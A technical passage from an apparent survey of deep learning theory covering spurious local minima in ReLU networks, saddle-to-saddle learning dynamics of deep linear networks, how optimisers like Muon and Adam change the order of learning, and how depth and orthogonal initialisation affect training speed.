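Ladewig and colleagues also compared this theory with nonlinear networks. A tanh network with two hidden layers, trained on Gaussian data, jumped at similar values of λ. This is a mild test because a linear function is optimal for such data. In a sigmoid network trained on MNIST, the effective rank of the weight matrices changed in steps and was similar in all layers when the penalty was strong. Below about 0.02, the ranks differed between layers and no longer changed in steps, and they conclude that a linear description fails there.

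### Activations create bad minima

Kawaguchi also extended the theorem to ReLU networks, but only by assuming that each path through the network is on or off at random, independently of the input and the weights. Averaging over these random switches gives a linear network, so the result follows. In a real ReLU network, the input and the weights determine which units are on, and the theorem is false without the assumption.

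*Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) gives an example with three inputs, (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and targets 0, 1 and 0. The inputs lie on a line, so the best linear model with a constant outputs ⅓ for all three, for a loss of ⅓. Two ReLU units can fit the targets exactly if one of them switches on at the middle input, which bends the line. If both units are on for all three inputs, however, the output is a straight line, and it stays straight under small changes to the weights. When that line is the best fit, the network is at a local minimum with a loss of ⅓, although a loss of 0 is possible.

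Their general theorem covers networks with a single output, constant offsets and one hidden layer of at least two units. If a linear model cannot fit the data perfectly and no two inputs are the same, the loss has infinitely many local minima that fit the data only as well as linear regression. This holds for ReLU, and even for an activation with slope 1 below zero and 1.001 above it. The theorem does not cover smooth activations such as tanh and sigmoid, but Yun and colleagues prove that the three-point example also has a bad local minimum with these activations.

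The theorem applies to almost any real dataset, but it does not show how often training ends at such a minimum. At least at the start of training, a wide network is far from the networks described here. If the weights are random and symmetric around zero and there are no offsets, each unit is on for a given input with probability ½, and the chance that 100 units are all on for that input is about 10⁻³⁰.

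Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, measured how often gradient descent gets stuck. Their student and teacher networks sum the outputs of ReLU units, and the teacher's weight vectors are orthonormal. They calculated the exact average loss over Gaussian inputs, so limited data could not explain a failure. For each pair of student and teacher sizes, they ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts. Wherever it stopped at a high loss, they used exact arithmetic to check that there was a true local minimum nearby. This proved that bad minima exist when the student and teacher have the same number of units, from 6 to 20.

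| Teacher units | Student units | Runs ending at a bad minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 34.6% |
| 10 | 11 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 15 | 80.3% |
| 15 | 16 | 10.1% |
| 19 | 19 | 93.4% |
| 19 | 20 | 49.1% |

These minima are not very bad. In the six-unit case the loss is 0.025, compared with 0.27 for the best linear function with a constant term on the same task. One student unit points away from its teacher unit, and the other five adjust to make up for most of the error.

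### Extra width makes the traps rare

Safran and Shamir found no bad minima in any student with at least two more units than its teacher, though they tested only students with up to 20 units. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves part of this pattern by showing that adding one or two units turns several infinite families of symmetric bad minima into saddle points.

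Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, followed gradient flow from 10,000 random starts with a 17-unit teacher. It reached the global minimum in 13% of runs with 17 student units, 59% with 18 and 99.6% with 19. They sort the bad minima by the number of student units that point the wrong way. Adding one unit removes the minima with a single reversed unit, but some with two or more remain. In a separate comparison with 19 units, plain gradient descent reached the global minimum in 77.5% of runs, and in 99.5% when it also trained the output weights.

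Width does not always remove every bad minimum. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, for a three-unit teacher with two inputs and weight vectors at 0, 150 and 240 degrees, every student with at least three units has a bad local minimum. In wider students, several units collide at this minimum, so the network behaves like a narrower one. The proof does not establish how likely a random start is to reach it.

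The theorem that every local minimum is global therefore fails for networks with activations. Gradient descent still tends to find a global minimum in two-layer ReLU networks slightly wider than their teacher networks, but this evidence comes from small networks and Gaussian inputs. As in linear networks, weight decay creates a similar trap at zero in tanh and ReLU networks, because the penalty alone determines the curvature there. The stepwise loss of modes as the penalty grows carries over roughly when the penalty is strong, but not when it is weak.

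## What a deep network learns first

Training from small weights begins near the saddle point at zero, so what a network learns first depends on how it leaves that point. Saxe and colleagues solved the whole training path exactly for linear networks with one hidden layer.

### From matrices to a single equation

Take the task y_1 = 1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 and y_2 = 0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2. Its matrix M doubles the input (1, 1) and leaves (1, -1) unchanged, so it has one mode of strength 2 and one of strength 1. For a network with weight matrices W_1 and W_2, gradient flow on half the mean squared error gives

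τ dW_1/dt = W_2ᵀ(M - W_2 W_1)C, τ dW_2/dt = (M - W_2 W_1)C W_1ᵀ.

Here τ is the inverse of the learning rate, so t counts training steps (earlier examples set τ to 1). C is the matrix of correlations between the inputs. For whitened inputs, C is the identity matrix and drops out.

The equations still mix all the weights. If M = U S Vᵀ is the singular value decomposition, with the mode strengths on the diagonal of S, substituting A = W_1 V and B = UᵀW_2 removes the rotations U and V:

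τ dA/dt = Bᵀ(S - BA), τ dB/dt = (S - BA)Aᵀ.

Column a_k of A now holds the weights from the input direction of mode k to the hidden units, and row b_k of B holds the weights from the hidden units to its output direction. In these terms the loss is

½ Σ_k (s_k - a_k·b_k)² + ½ Σ_(j≠k) (a_j·b_k)².

Gradient flow on the first sum makes a_k and b_k grow and turn towards each other. The second sum pushes the vectors of different modes towards right angles, so the modes compete for the hidden units.

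The aligned starting weights of Saxe and colleagues remove the competition. Each mode has its own direction among the hidden units, perpendicular to the others, with both a_k and b_k along it, so every term of the second sum is zero and stays zero. What remains for each mode is the two-weight problem abx, with the lengths of a_k and b_k as a and b, and with a² - b² constant. Saxe and colleagues trace this constant to a symmetry. Doubling a and halving b leaves the loss unchanged, and Noether's theorem, a result from physics, links such symmetries to conserved quantities. The constant makes it possible to replace the two equations with one. Write u = ab for the strength that the network has reached and c for a² - b². Since (a² + b²)² = c² + 4u²,

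τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s - u) = √(c² + 4u²) (s - u).

If the two weights start equal, c is zero and

τ du/dt = 2u(s - u).

The quickest way to solve this is to follow the ratio u/(s - u), the part of the mode already learned divided by the part still missing. Its rate of change is 2s/τ times its current value, so it grows exponentially. Starting from u₀ and rearranging gives the S-shaped curve used earlier, now with τ:

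u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ - 1) e^(-2st/τ)).

### Plateaus, jumps and order

Setting the ratio to 1 gives the half-way time stated earlier, multiplied by τ. Starting from u₀ = 0.001, the mode of strength 2 is halfway at 1.90τ and the mode of strength 1 at 3.45τ. When the strong mode is halfway, the weak one has reached only 4% of its full strength. In a one-layer model, both modes are halfway at 0.69τ, because a stronger mode grows faster in proportion to how much further it has to go. With two layers, a mode's strength also sets the rate of its exponential growth early in training, while the remaining error hardly changes.

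Each mode rises from 10% to 90% of its final strength in 2.2τ/s, however small its initial strength u₀. The wait before the rise grows with the logarithm of 1/u₀, without limit. If u₀ is one millionth instead of one thousandth, the strong mode reaches half its final strength at 3.6τ and the weak one at 6.9τ. At t = 5τ the strong mode is then complete and the weak one is at 2%, so the loss has fallen from 2.5 to 0.48. It stays close to 0.5 until the weak mode rises. During this plateau the network is near the saddle point where it has learned only the strong mode.

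### When the assumptions do not hold

The exact solution assumes weights that line up with the modes, and real training does not start that way. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, show that this matters little if the weights start small, because training then produces much of the alignment. Near zero the product W_2 W_1 is negligible, so the weights grow along each mode at a rate proportional to its strength and soon point mostly along the strongest one. If random weights start at size ε, then by the time the weights along the strongest mode reach a size of about 1, those along the second have reached only about ε^(1 - s_2/s_1). For s_1 = 2, s_2 = 1 and ε = 0.0001, that is 0.01.

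The order in which the network learns the modes depends on how much their strengths differ. If all the modes are equally strong, the network learns them together after a single initial plateau, as Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations.

The modes are learned sooner when the two layers start with unequal weights. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.001 for both modes, so that c is almost 1 and u₀ is again 0.001. The general equation then gives half-way times of 0.48τ and 0.60τ. The strong mode is still learned first, but only slightly before the weak one, and there is no plateau. Large starting weights in both layers also remove the plateau.

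The effect of unwhitened inputs is easiest to see when the inputs vary along the same directions as the modes. Saxe and colleagues show that the modes still separate in this case. If the input along a mode has variance d, the equation becomes

τ du/dt = 2u(s - du),

where s is now the correlation between that input and its output. The mode ends at s/d, but s alone sets its growth rate. An input with variance 4 and a correct weight of 0.5 has s = 2, and from u₀ = 0.001 it is halfway to its final value at 1.55τ. An input with variance 1 and a correct weight of 1 takes 3.45τ. The network learns the smaller weight first because its input varies more. "Strongest first" therefore refers to correlations in the data, which need not reflect how much each input matters for the answer.

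Deeper networks follow a similar equation with a different power of u. In a recurrent network trained on sequences, the timing of the inputs also helps determine the order of learning.

### Tests with activations

Saxe and colleagues compared their theory with a tanh network that had one hidden layer of 32 units. The data had 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated from a five-level binary tree so that items on neighbouring branches shared most of their features. In such data the strong modes separate broad groups and the weak ones separate close relatives. The tanh network's modes rose along curves like those of the theory, but with some delay. They measured this delay as a fraction of the predicted half-way time, over 100 random starts, and attributed it to competition between modes and saturation of the tanh units.

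This is an easy test for a linear theory because the 32 input patterns were orthogonal, so a linear network could have fitted any set of answers to them. Saxe and colleagues cautioned that the match may depend on the problem. They expected formulas like theirs to describe a tanh network well early in training, while the summed inputs to its units are small, and to become less accurate once the units leave their nearly linear range.

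A harder test uses a task that no linear network can learn from the raw inputs. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units on five "skills". Each skill is to determine whether three particular bits, out of 32, contain an even or odd number of ones. Five further bits indicate which skill an example tests. The skills are equally difficult, but skill k appears with frequency proportional to k^(-1.6).

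Nam and colleagues' model, Σ a_k b_k g_k(x), already contains a function g_k for each skill. Each product a_k b_k follows the same S-shaped curve as a mode, with the skill's frequency in place of the mode's strength. A real network has to learn g_k, which takes time. They represent this delay with one constant, fitted to a network trained on a single skill. The best-fitting value slows learning by a factor of 22. Without further fitting, the model then predicted when each of the five skills would appear in the ReLU network. According to the formula, the fifth skill, which is about 13 times rarer than the first, should take about 13 times as long to appear.

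They also trained a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, on the same kind of task, with frequency falling more steeply, as k^(-1.9). The time each skill took to reach 5% of its full strength grew in proportion to k^1.9, as the formula predicts.

The model matches the start of each rise better than the end. The ReLU network took longer than the model to perfect a skill, because it spreads each skill over several hidden units that learn at different speeds, and the slowest units produce a long tail. The data also favor the theory, because each example tests exactly one skill, whereas real abilities often build on one another. Still, the network had to learn a nonlinear function, and one constant was enough to predict the timing of five skills.

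### The conserved quantity with activations

The conserved quantity behind the solution survives activations to different degrees. With ReLU, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number changes nothing, so the difference between the total squared weights of neighbouring layers stays constant, as in a linear network. Smooth activations lack this symmetry. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, derive the exact rate at which the difference drifts. It depends on

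φ(z) = zσ'(z) - σ(z),

where σ is the activation and z is a unit's summed input. For a linear unit φ is zero. For tanh it is about -⅔z³ when z is small, which gives -0.0007 at z = 0.1, but it reaches -0.34 at z = 1. Layers of a tanh network therefore stay balanced during the first plateau, and the balance can fail after it.

Rawal and DeWeese use this result to follow deep networks with smooth activations as they leave the first saddle. Their networks have one output and are trained on the outputs of a teacher network with several hidden features. The student first learns a single direction, the correlation between the inputs and the target output, and the student's overlaps with all the teacher's features grow together in fixed proportions rather than one at a time.

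The linear theory predicts this too, although it looks like a counterexample to learning in stages. With a single output, the input-output correlations form a single row of numbers, which has only one mode. Several features of the teacher can contribute to that mode, and when the weights are small, learning initially separates modes rather than features. The result covers only the first departure and requires a nonzero correlation, so it doesn't apply to tasks such as XOR.

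### Stages in other architectures

Many larger networks also learn simple things first, though "simple" need not mean "strongly correlated". *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes transformers as typically learning low-order interactions, which involve few inputs at once, before higher-order ones, citing *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) and *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024). A linear network responds only to correlations between pairs of variables, so it is at most a suggestive parallel.

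Zhang and colleagues offer a more general explanation, based on the number of units that a network effectively uses. A solution available to a narrow network is also a point of zero gradient for a wider one, since the extra units can copy existing ones or stay at zero. Such points are often saddles, connected by paths on which the wide network behaves like a narrow one. If training follows these paths, each plateau corresponds to a solution of a smaller network, and at each drop in the loss the network begins to use one or a few more units. Linear networks gain rank in this way, ReLU networks gain kinks, convolutional networks gain kernels, and self-attention models gain attention heads.

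In a model whose output is quadratic in the first-layer weights, such as a simplified attention layer without softmax, the separation comes from the starting weights, unlike in linear networks. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the equation dv/dt = v². If one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.008, the first reaches 1 at t = 99, while the second is still at 0.04. Under the linear equation dv/dt = v, the second unit would always be 80% as large as the first. The quadratic model therefore learns one unit at a time even if the data contain no strongest mode. When Zhang and colleagues made all the modes in the data equally strong, the later plateaus disappeared in the linear network but only became shorter in the simplified attention layer.

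Zhang and colleagues think that tanh networks, by contrast, probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general. Small weights in a tanh network first align with the strongest mode, as in a linear network, but once the tanh units leave their linear range, no path keeps the network equivalent to one with a single unit. For deep ReLU networks, *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that along the best direction out of the saddle at zero, the largest singular value in layer l is at least l^(1/4) times as large as any other. This guarantees only a weak preference for one mode, since the factor is 2 in the sixteenth layer.

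### The optimiser can change the order

All these results assume gradient descent, but developers train most large models with other optimisers. DeepSeek used one of the newest, Muon, to train DeepSeek-V4. Muon sets all the nonzero singular values of each weight matrix's gradient to about 1, so every direction in the update has about the same size.

Muon removes the effect that makes gradient descent learn strong modes first. With aligned weights and the simplest version of Muon, which has no momentum and uses the whole dataset at each step, both weights of a mode grow at the same constant speed until ab reaches s. A mode that starts near zero therefore finishes after a time proportional to √s. All modes grow at the same time, so the weakest finishes first. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) contrast this with gradient descent, where the time to escape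 each saddle is proportional to 1/s.

Dragutinović and colleagues looked for the same effect in a convolutional network with activations, which they trained with the full version of Muon on small random batches. They added one bright pixel to each handwritten digit, whose position gave away the class, and tested the network on images where the pixel and the digit disagreed. With stochastic gradient descent, which is gradient descent on random batches, the network relied on the digit for much of training. With Muon it began to use the pixel earlier, and in the end it followed the pixel more often than the digit. Learning in order of strength helped here because the digit was the stronger feature. When they made the pixel brighter, Muon did better, because gradient descent then learned the pixel first.

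Noise complicates the picture. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, point out that small batches give Muon a noisy gradient. If a gradient is much smaller than its noise, its sign is nearly random, and the average of that sign is roughly proportional to the gradient itself. The strength of the mode then affects its speed again. For a two-layer linear network and large noise, the average path follows, after a change of time scale,

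du/dt = √u (s - u).

The table shows how much of the mode of strength 1 each method has learned by the time it has learned half of the mode of strength 2. Both modes start at 0.001.

| Model and training method | Progress of the weak mode |
|---|---|
| One layer, gradient flow | 50% |
| Two layers, gradient flow | 4% |
| Two layers, simplified Muon without noise | 100% |
| Two layers, simplified Muon with large noise | 32% |

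According to this formula, noise restores the order of learning but not the clear stages. In simulations, Jacobs and Burkholz found that small batches separated the modes more sharply than the formula predicts. They suggest that the formula treats the noise as more uniform than it is. Extra layers also widen the separation.

Their evidence from larger models is indirect. With smaller batches, an image transformer trained with Muon on ImageNet ended with a lower effective rank, meaning that its weights used fewer independent directions. A language model with 162 million weights showed the same trend, but quadrupling the batch size raised its total effective rank by only 0.6%. Both measurements are of the final network, so they do not establish which modes it learned first. Noise did not always restore the order of learning. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues used small batches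 to train a linear network with several kinds of input and output, and the simplified Muon still memorised the training pairs, whereas stochastic gradient descent found the structure the pairs shared.

Adam, the usual default optimiser, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. Without the running averages, each step would depend only on the sign of the gradient. If every mode also had its own pair of weights, this would give the same equations as the simplified Muon, so Adam should also weaken the order in which modes are learned. The size of this effect in a real network probably depends on the averaging and on how the modes are spread over individual weights. In the pixel experiment, stochastic gradient descent reached a higher peak accuracy than Adam on plain digits, which is consistent with this expectation but does not confirm it.

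Deep linear networks trained by gradient descent from small weights learn stronger modes first. The same form of relationship describes when skills emerge in the sparse-parity task, with one new constant that fits all five skills. In tanh networks and in larger networks trained by gradient descent from small weights, at most the general tendency carries over, because the stages of learning may depend on the starting weights or the complexity of the function instead of the strength of the modes. Under Muon without noise, the order fails even in linear networks, so activations are not the cause.

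## Depth and training speed

The S-shaped curves of the two-layer network have a counterpart at every depth. With L weight matrices, a mode that starts aligned has one weight in each layer, and its strength u is the product of all L weights. Gradient flow moves each weight at a speed equal to the product of the other weights times the remaining error s - u. If the weights start equal, each of them is u^(1/L), and adding the L contributions gives the depth equation that Saxe and colleagues derived:

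τ du/dt = L u^(2-2/L) (s - u).

With L = 1 the power of u is zero and the equation describes plain regression. With L = 2 it is the equation from the previous section.

### The delay comes from small starting weights

If s = 1 and the mode starts at u = 0.001, its initial growth rate, in units of 1/τ, is about 1 with one layer, 0.002 with two and 0.00004 with ten. The mode reaches u = 0.5 after 3.45τ in the two-layer network and after 32τ in the ten-layer one.

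The delay disappears if the mode's initial strength is near one, because u^(2-2/L) is then also near one at any depth. The factor L still makes deeper networks learn faster. For example, when u = 1 and s = 2, the mode grows at a rate of L/τ.

This advantage holds only for infinitely small steps. At the solution, the loss has its largest curvature, L s^(2-2/L), in the direction that changes all L weights together. Gradient descent diverges if the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by this curvature. For s = 1 the limit is 2/L, which is 1 for two layers and 0.2 for ten, so the smaller learning rate that deeper networks need cancels the factor L.

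The table counts approximate steps for s = 1, if each network uses 5% of its own maximum learning rate.

| Weight matrices | Steps from 0.001 to 0.5 | Steps from 0.5 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 16 |
| 2 | 69 | 22 |
| 10 | 3,150 | 29 |
| 100 | 8,930 | 31 |
| Infinitely many | 10,050 | 31 |

Even in the first column, the number of steps approaches a limit as L grows, because the power of u rises only from 1 at L = 2 to 2 as L goes to infinity. Saxe and colleagues showed that an infinitely deep linear network is slower than a shallow one by a finite number of steps, proportional to s/u₀, although each step takes more computation in a deeper network.

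They tested this on MNIST, using linear networks with 3 to 100 layers, counting the input and output, and so 2 to 99 weight matrices. Each hidden layer had 1,000 units, and the weights started aligned with the modes, at a strength of 0.001. At each depth they tried twenty learning rates, kept the fastest and recorded how many steps the training error took to fall below a fixed threshold. The learning time levelled off as depth increased, and the best learning rate fell roughly as one over the depth, as the theory predicts.

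### Random weights and dynamical isometry

Choosing aligned starting weights requires knowing the modes of the task in advance. People usually draw each weight independently at random instead, often from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/N for layers of N units. This scaling preserves the length of a typical vector as it passes through a layer. Saxe and colleagues found that learning time on MNIST grew with depth when they used scaled random weights, but not when they made each weight matrix a random orthogonal matrix. Orthogonal matrices are rotations, possibly with a reflection, and satisfy WᵀW = I. Training each layer in advance to reproduce its input worked as well as orthogonal weights. The advantage of these two methods over scaled random weights was modest at around six layers and larger in deeper networks.

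The difference lies in the singular values of the product W_L ... W_1. A large Gaussian matrix with this scaling stretches some directions by nearly 2 and almost erases others. In a product of such matrices these distortions accumulate. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, give the largest squared singular value of the product as

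(L + 1)^(L+1) / L^L,

which is 4 for one layer, 28.5 for ten and 273 for a hundred. The average of the squared singular values stays at 1, so most of them must be close to zero. A deep Gaussian network therefore preserves the length of a typical vector by greatly amplifying a few of its components and discarding the rest.

The gradient for any layer contains the product of the layers above it, so the error signal undergoes the same distortion on its way back. Components of the error along directions with small singular values barely reach the early layers. If the weight matrices are orthogonal, their product is too, so its singular values are all 1 at any depth and every component of the error arrives at full size.

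Saxe and colleagues called this property dynamical isometry. A network has it if nearly all the singular values of its end-to-end Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, are close to 1. For a linear network, the Jacobian is just W. Gaussian weights meet only the weaker condition that the average squared singular value is 1.

Saxe and colleagues' evidence for orthogonal weights came partly from experiments. According to *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026), Hu and colleagues later gave the first proof that these weights speed up training in deep linear networks.

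### When depth speeds up learning

In the depth equation, a deep network can at best avoid being much slower than a shallow one. In *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, Arora, Cohen and Hazan found that depth can also speed up training. They derived how the single matrix W moves when gradient flow trains all the layers of a balanced network. With one output, W is a row of numbers that moves as it would in regression, except that depth multiplies the learning rate by |W|^(2-2/L), where |W| is the row's Euclidean length, and multiplies the part of the gradient along W by a further factor of L. Neither factor depends on the width of the hidden layers. Since W starts near zero, it points roughly in the direction it has moved so far, so the extra factor of L acts like momentum.

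Suppose two weights have correct values 10 and 1, each has its own training example, and the loss is a quarter of the fourth power of the error. In linear regression, a step with learning rate η multiplies each error e by 1 - ηe². The first error starts at 10, so η must stay below 0.02, and the second error then shrinks by at most 2% per step. In a two-layer network, learning the first weight raises |W| to about 10, which speeds up learning of the second weight about tenfold. By then the first error is small, so the larger steps are safe. The net gain is less than tenfold because the base learning rate must be lower while the first weight is growing.

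With squared error, each step multiplies both errors by 1 - η, so large errors do not slow the reduction of small ones, and depth has no such slowdown to correct. The experiments in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* are consistent with this. On a regression task with 2,565 measurements from gas sensors, and with the learning rate tuned for each network, extra layers slowed training slightly under squared error and sped it up considerably under fourth-power error. A three-layer linear network trained with gradient descent was faster than a single layer trained with AdaGrad or AdaDelta, two methods that adapt the learning rate. A single layer trained with Adam was considerably faster than that three-layer network, and extra layers made Adam faster still.

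Small starting weights limit this. On the same task, a four-layer network with weights starting near zero made no visible progress for about 65,000 steps, and an eight-layer one was still stuck after 100,000. When each matrix started close to the identity, both networks improved immediately and trained faster than a single layer.

Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*, found an advantage under squared error too. The variance of their i-th input falls as i^(-a), and its correct weight is proportional to i^(-b). The difficulty of the task depends on

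p = (a + 2b - 1)/a.

The task is hard if p is below 1, which means that inputs with little variance still have sizeable correct weights. With one layer, the loss falls with training time t as t^(-p). With L layers it falls as t^(-q), where

q = pL / (1 + p(L - 1)).

For p = 0.5, the exponent q is 0.5 for one layer, 0.67 for two and 0.91 for ten. To cut the loss by a factor of 100, a one-layer network needs 10,000 times as much training time, a two-layer network 1,000 times and a ten-layer network about 160 times. For easy tasks, with p above 1, q equals p at every depth.

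The cause is again the factor |W|^(2-2/L). On a hard task, W keeps getting longer as the network learns the many weak inputs, so learning keeps accelerating, whereas on an easy task its length soon settles. The exponents apply after the network has moved away from zero, and the time this takes grows quickly with depth. If the starting weights have scale ε, the time is proportional to ln(1/ε) for two layers and to ε^(-(L-2)) for more. Watanabe and colleagues prove that the exponents for hard tasks also hold when the weights start at ordinary size, but deep networks need very many inputs before the effect becomes clear.

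Their theorem assumes gradient flow, and finite steps could remove the speedup. The factor that accelerates learning also multiplies the curvature of the loss, so a deeper network needs a smaller constant learning rate to stay stable until the end of training. A rough calculation suggests that the two effects cancel when the one-layer network uses its own largest stable learning rate. This would fit the slight slowdown under squared error in the gas-sensor experiment. Watanabe and colleagues leave finite-step training as an open question.

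### When depth slows learning exponentially

Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, proved a much more pessimistic result for networks with one unit per layer. The number of training steps grows exponentially with depth, except with exponentially small probability over the random initialization. The loss depends only on the product of the L weights. If the initial weights are independent with mean zero and variance one, their product is almost always tiny in deep networks, and so are the gradients. For Gaussian weights, the typical size of the product is about 0.002 for L = 10 and 10^(-28) for L = 100, even though the average of its square is 1.

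Starting every weight near 1 does not help if the target is negative. If the target is -1, the product has to fall from near 1 through zero, so all the weights shrink together. Once they reach 0.5, the gradient for each weight is about 0.016 in a seven-layer network and 2 × 10^(-9) in a thirty-layer one. Progress resumes only when one weight becomes negative. This is the same flat saddle at zero, and Shamir proved that crossing it also takes exponentially many steps. Orthogonal weights have the same weakness. With one unit per layer, they can only be 1 or -1, and if their product has the wrong sign, gradient descent may never converge.

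One unit per layer is an extreme case, because wide matrices can reverse a direction gradually by rotating it. But width alone may not prevent training time from growing exponentially with depth. Shamir also trained networks of up to eight layers with 25-by-25 matrices to reproduce the negative of the identity matrix, and concluded that exponential growth can occur there too.

These results do not contradict one another, because they assume different losses, starting weights and tasks.

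| Work | Loss | Starting weights | Task | Effect of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxe and colleagues | Squared error | Aligned with the modes or orthogonal | MNIST | At most a finite delay |
| *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* | Fourth power | Near zero for two or three layers, near identity for more | One output, weights of unequal size | Faster |
| Watanabe and colleagues | Squared error | Random, small or of ordinary size | Many weak inputs that matter | Faster in gradient flow |
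| Shamir | Squared or logistic | Independent random, or near 1 | One unit per layer, negative target | Exponentially slower |

The most important difference is the initial strength of the modes, including its sign. If the modes start far from zero with the correct sign, training avoids the delay, and only then do the loss and the spread of the inputs determine whether extra layers help.

### Isometry with activations

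With activations, the Jacobian is a product of the weight matrices and diagonal matrices that hold the slope of each unit's activation. Orthogonal weights no longer guarantee isometry, because the slopes can shrink some directions. For tanh, whose slope is at most 1, Saxe and colleagues multiplied the orthogonal weights by a gain g and computed the singular values numerically for a network of 100 layers with 1,000 units each. Below g = 1, the signal shrinks toward zero and the singular values become extremely small. Well above 1, the singular values spread out. At g = 1, a sizeable fraction of them stayed within a fixed range despite the depth, even when the inputs were large enough to saturate tanh in the first layers. A gain of 1.1 did little harm.

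Pennington and colleagues derived the whole distribution of singular values for very wide networks and found that ReLU networks cannot achieve isometry. About half the units are off, so each layer erases half the directions, and the weights must stretch the others by √2 to keep the average squared singular value at 1. For an orthogonal ReLU network of 100 layers, their formula gives a largest squared singular value of about 270, almost the same as the 273 of a linear network with Gaussian weights, so by this measure ReLU removes the benefit of orthogonal weights.

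They also analysed hard tanh, which is a straight line between -1 and 1 and flat outside. With 100 layers and 99% of the units on the straight part, the largest squared singular value is only about 2.7. A network of L layers stays near isometry if no more than about one unit in L is off the straight part. The result for linear networks holds here because the network is almost linear when training starts.

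Training experiments supported this prediction. Pennington and colleagues trained 200-layer networks without skip connections or normalisation on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They set the average squared singular value to 1 in every network and tuned the learning rate for each. With each of four optimisers, tanh networks with orthogonal weights in the nearly linear range learned several orders of magnitude faster than ReLU networks. For ReLU networks, and for tanh networks with larger weights, the choice between orthogonal and Gaussian weights made little difference. This may explain why earlier attempts to use orthogonal weights in nonlinear networks had given mixed results.

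The best learning rate for orthogonal tanh networks fell as 1/L with depth L, as in linear networks, but training time grew as √L instead of staying constant. The fastest networks started slightly away from perfect isometry, and their singular values stayed closer together later in training.

A network can be isometric without being nearly linear. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (Rosseau, Müller and Nowé, 2026) uses an activation that groups the units' input sums into pairs and sorts each pair, so that (1, 3) and (3, 1) both become (3, 1). Sorting only exchanges numbers, so with orthogonal weights all the singular values are exactly 1 for almost every input. Earlier work showed that such networks can approximate any function whose output never changes faster than its input. The restriction to nearly linear networks therefore applies to activations that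 act on each unit separately, which include nearly all the common ones.

Theorists have only recently explained the benefit of orthogonal weights at realistic widths. In the limit of infinite width, the neural tangent kernel is the same for orthogonal and Gaussian weights, so it cannot explain any difference between them. Guillen and Gerken (2026), in *Criticality and Saturation in Orthogonal Neural Networks*, calculated the first corrections for finite width. In tanh networks, these corrections stabilize as depth increases with orthogonal weights but not with Gaussian weights. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) reaches a compatible result for the end-to-end Jacobian. With orthogonal weights, the spread of the Jacobian's squared singular values shrinks with depth as fast as their average, so the Jacobian is better conditioned than with Gaussian weights.

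### Orthogonal weights in recent networks

Few large networks today depend on orthogonal starting weights, because most have skip connections, which keep them near isometry at the start, and normalisation layers, which control the size of the signal. Orthogonal weights are therefore tested most clearly in networks without either. Convolutional networks of this kind have trained at a depth of 10,000 layers from orthogonal weights.

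Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, removed the skip connections from transformers but kept the normalisation layers. They trained 24-layer models, whereas an earlier method for training such models had struggled beyond 12 layers. Their models did slightly worse than ordinary transformers at full numerical precision but much better after aggressive rounding of activations. The method combined orthogonal weights, a depth-dependent adjustment to the attention layers, and an optimiser that rescales whole matrices, as Muon does. Their analysis of simplified optimisers suggests that the choice of optimiser matters because whole-matrix updates preserve near-isometry during training, whereas updates that rescale each weight separately, like Adam's, can destroy it.

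Rosseau and colleagues also found that singular values matter during training, not only at the start. They studied how networks lose the ability to fit new tasks when they train on a sequence of tasks, starting each with the weights from the last. They added a penalty that pushes every singular value of each weight matrix towards 1 throughout training. On sequences of up to 1,000 tasks, and in reinforcement learning on simple video games, networks with this penalty kept learning at least as well as those with earlier remedies. The penalty also worked with ReLU, even though ReLU networks cannot be exactly isometric. This may be partly because it keeps adjusting the weights of units that are off for every input, which can switch them on again.

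Adding linear layers to a nonlinear network can also speed up its training. *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* reports that replacing each fully connected weight matrix of a small convolutional network for MNIST with a product of two matrices made training considerably faster, while adding about 15% more weights. Cohen and Razin count this among the practical uses of linear networks. Watanabe and colleagues found a weaker effect of depth in ordinary ReLU networks. Deeper networks reached a lower loss late in training on a hard task but had no consistent advantage on an easy one.

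In orthogonal tanh networks near the critical gain, as in deep linear networks, the best learning rate is proportional to one over the depth. Orthogonal weights make training time independent of depth in linear networks, but they only weaken the dependence in these tanh networks, where training time still grows as √L for depth L. The linear result for orthogonal weights doesn't carry over to plain ReLU networks. Extra layers also speed up learning on hard tasks in nonlinear networks, though the evidence comes from small networks and the size of the speedup may differ.

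## Depth and the kind of solution training finds

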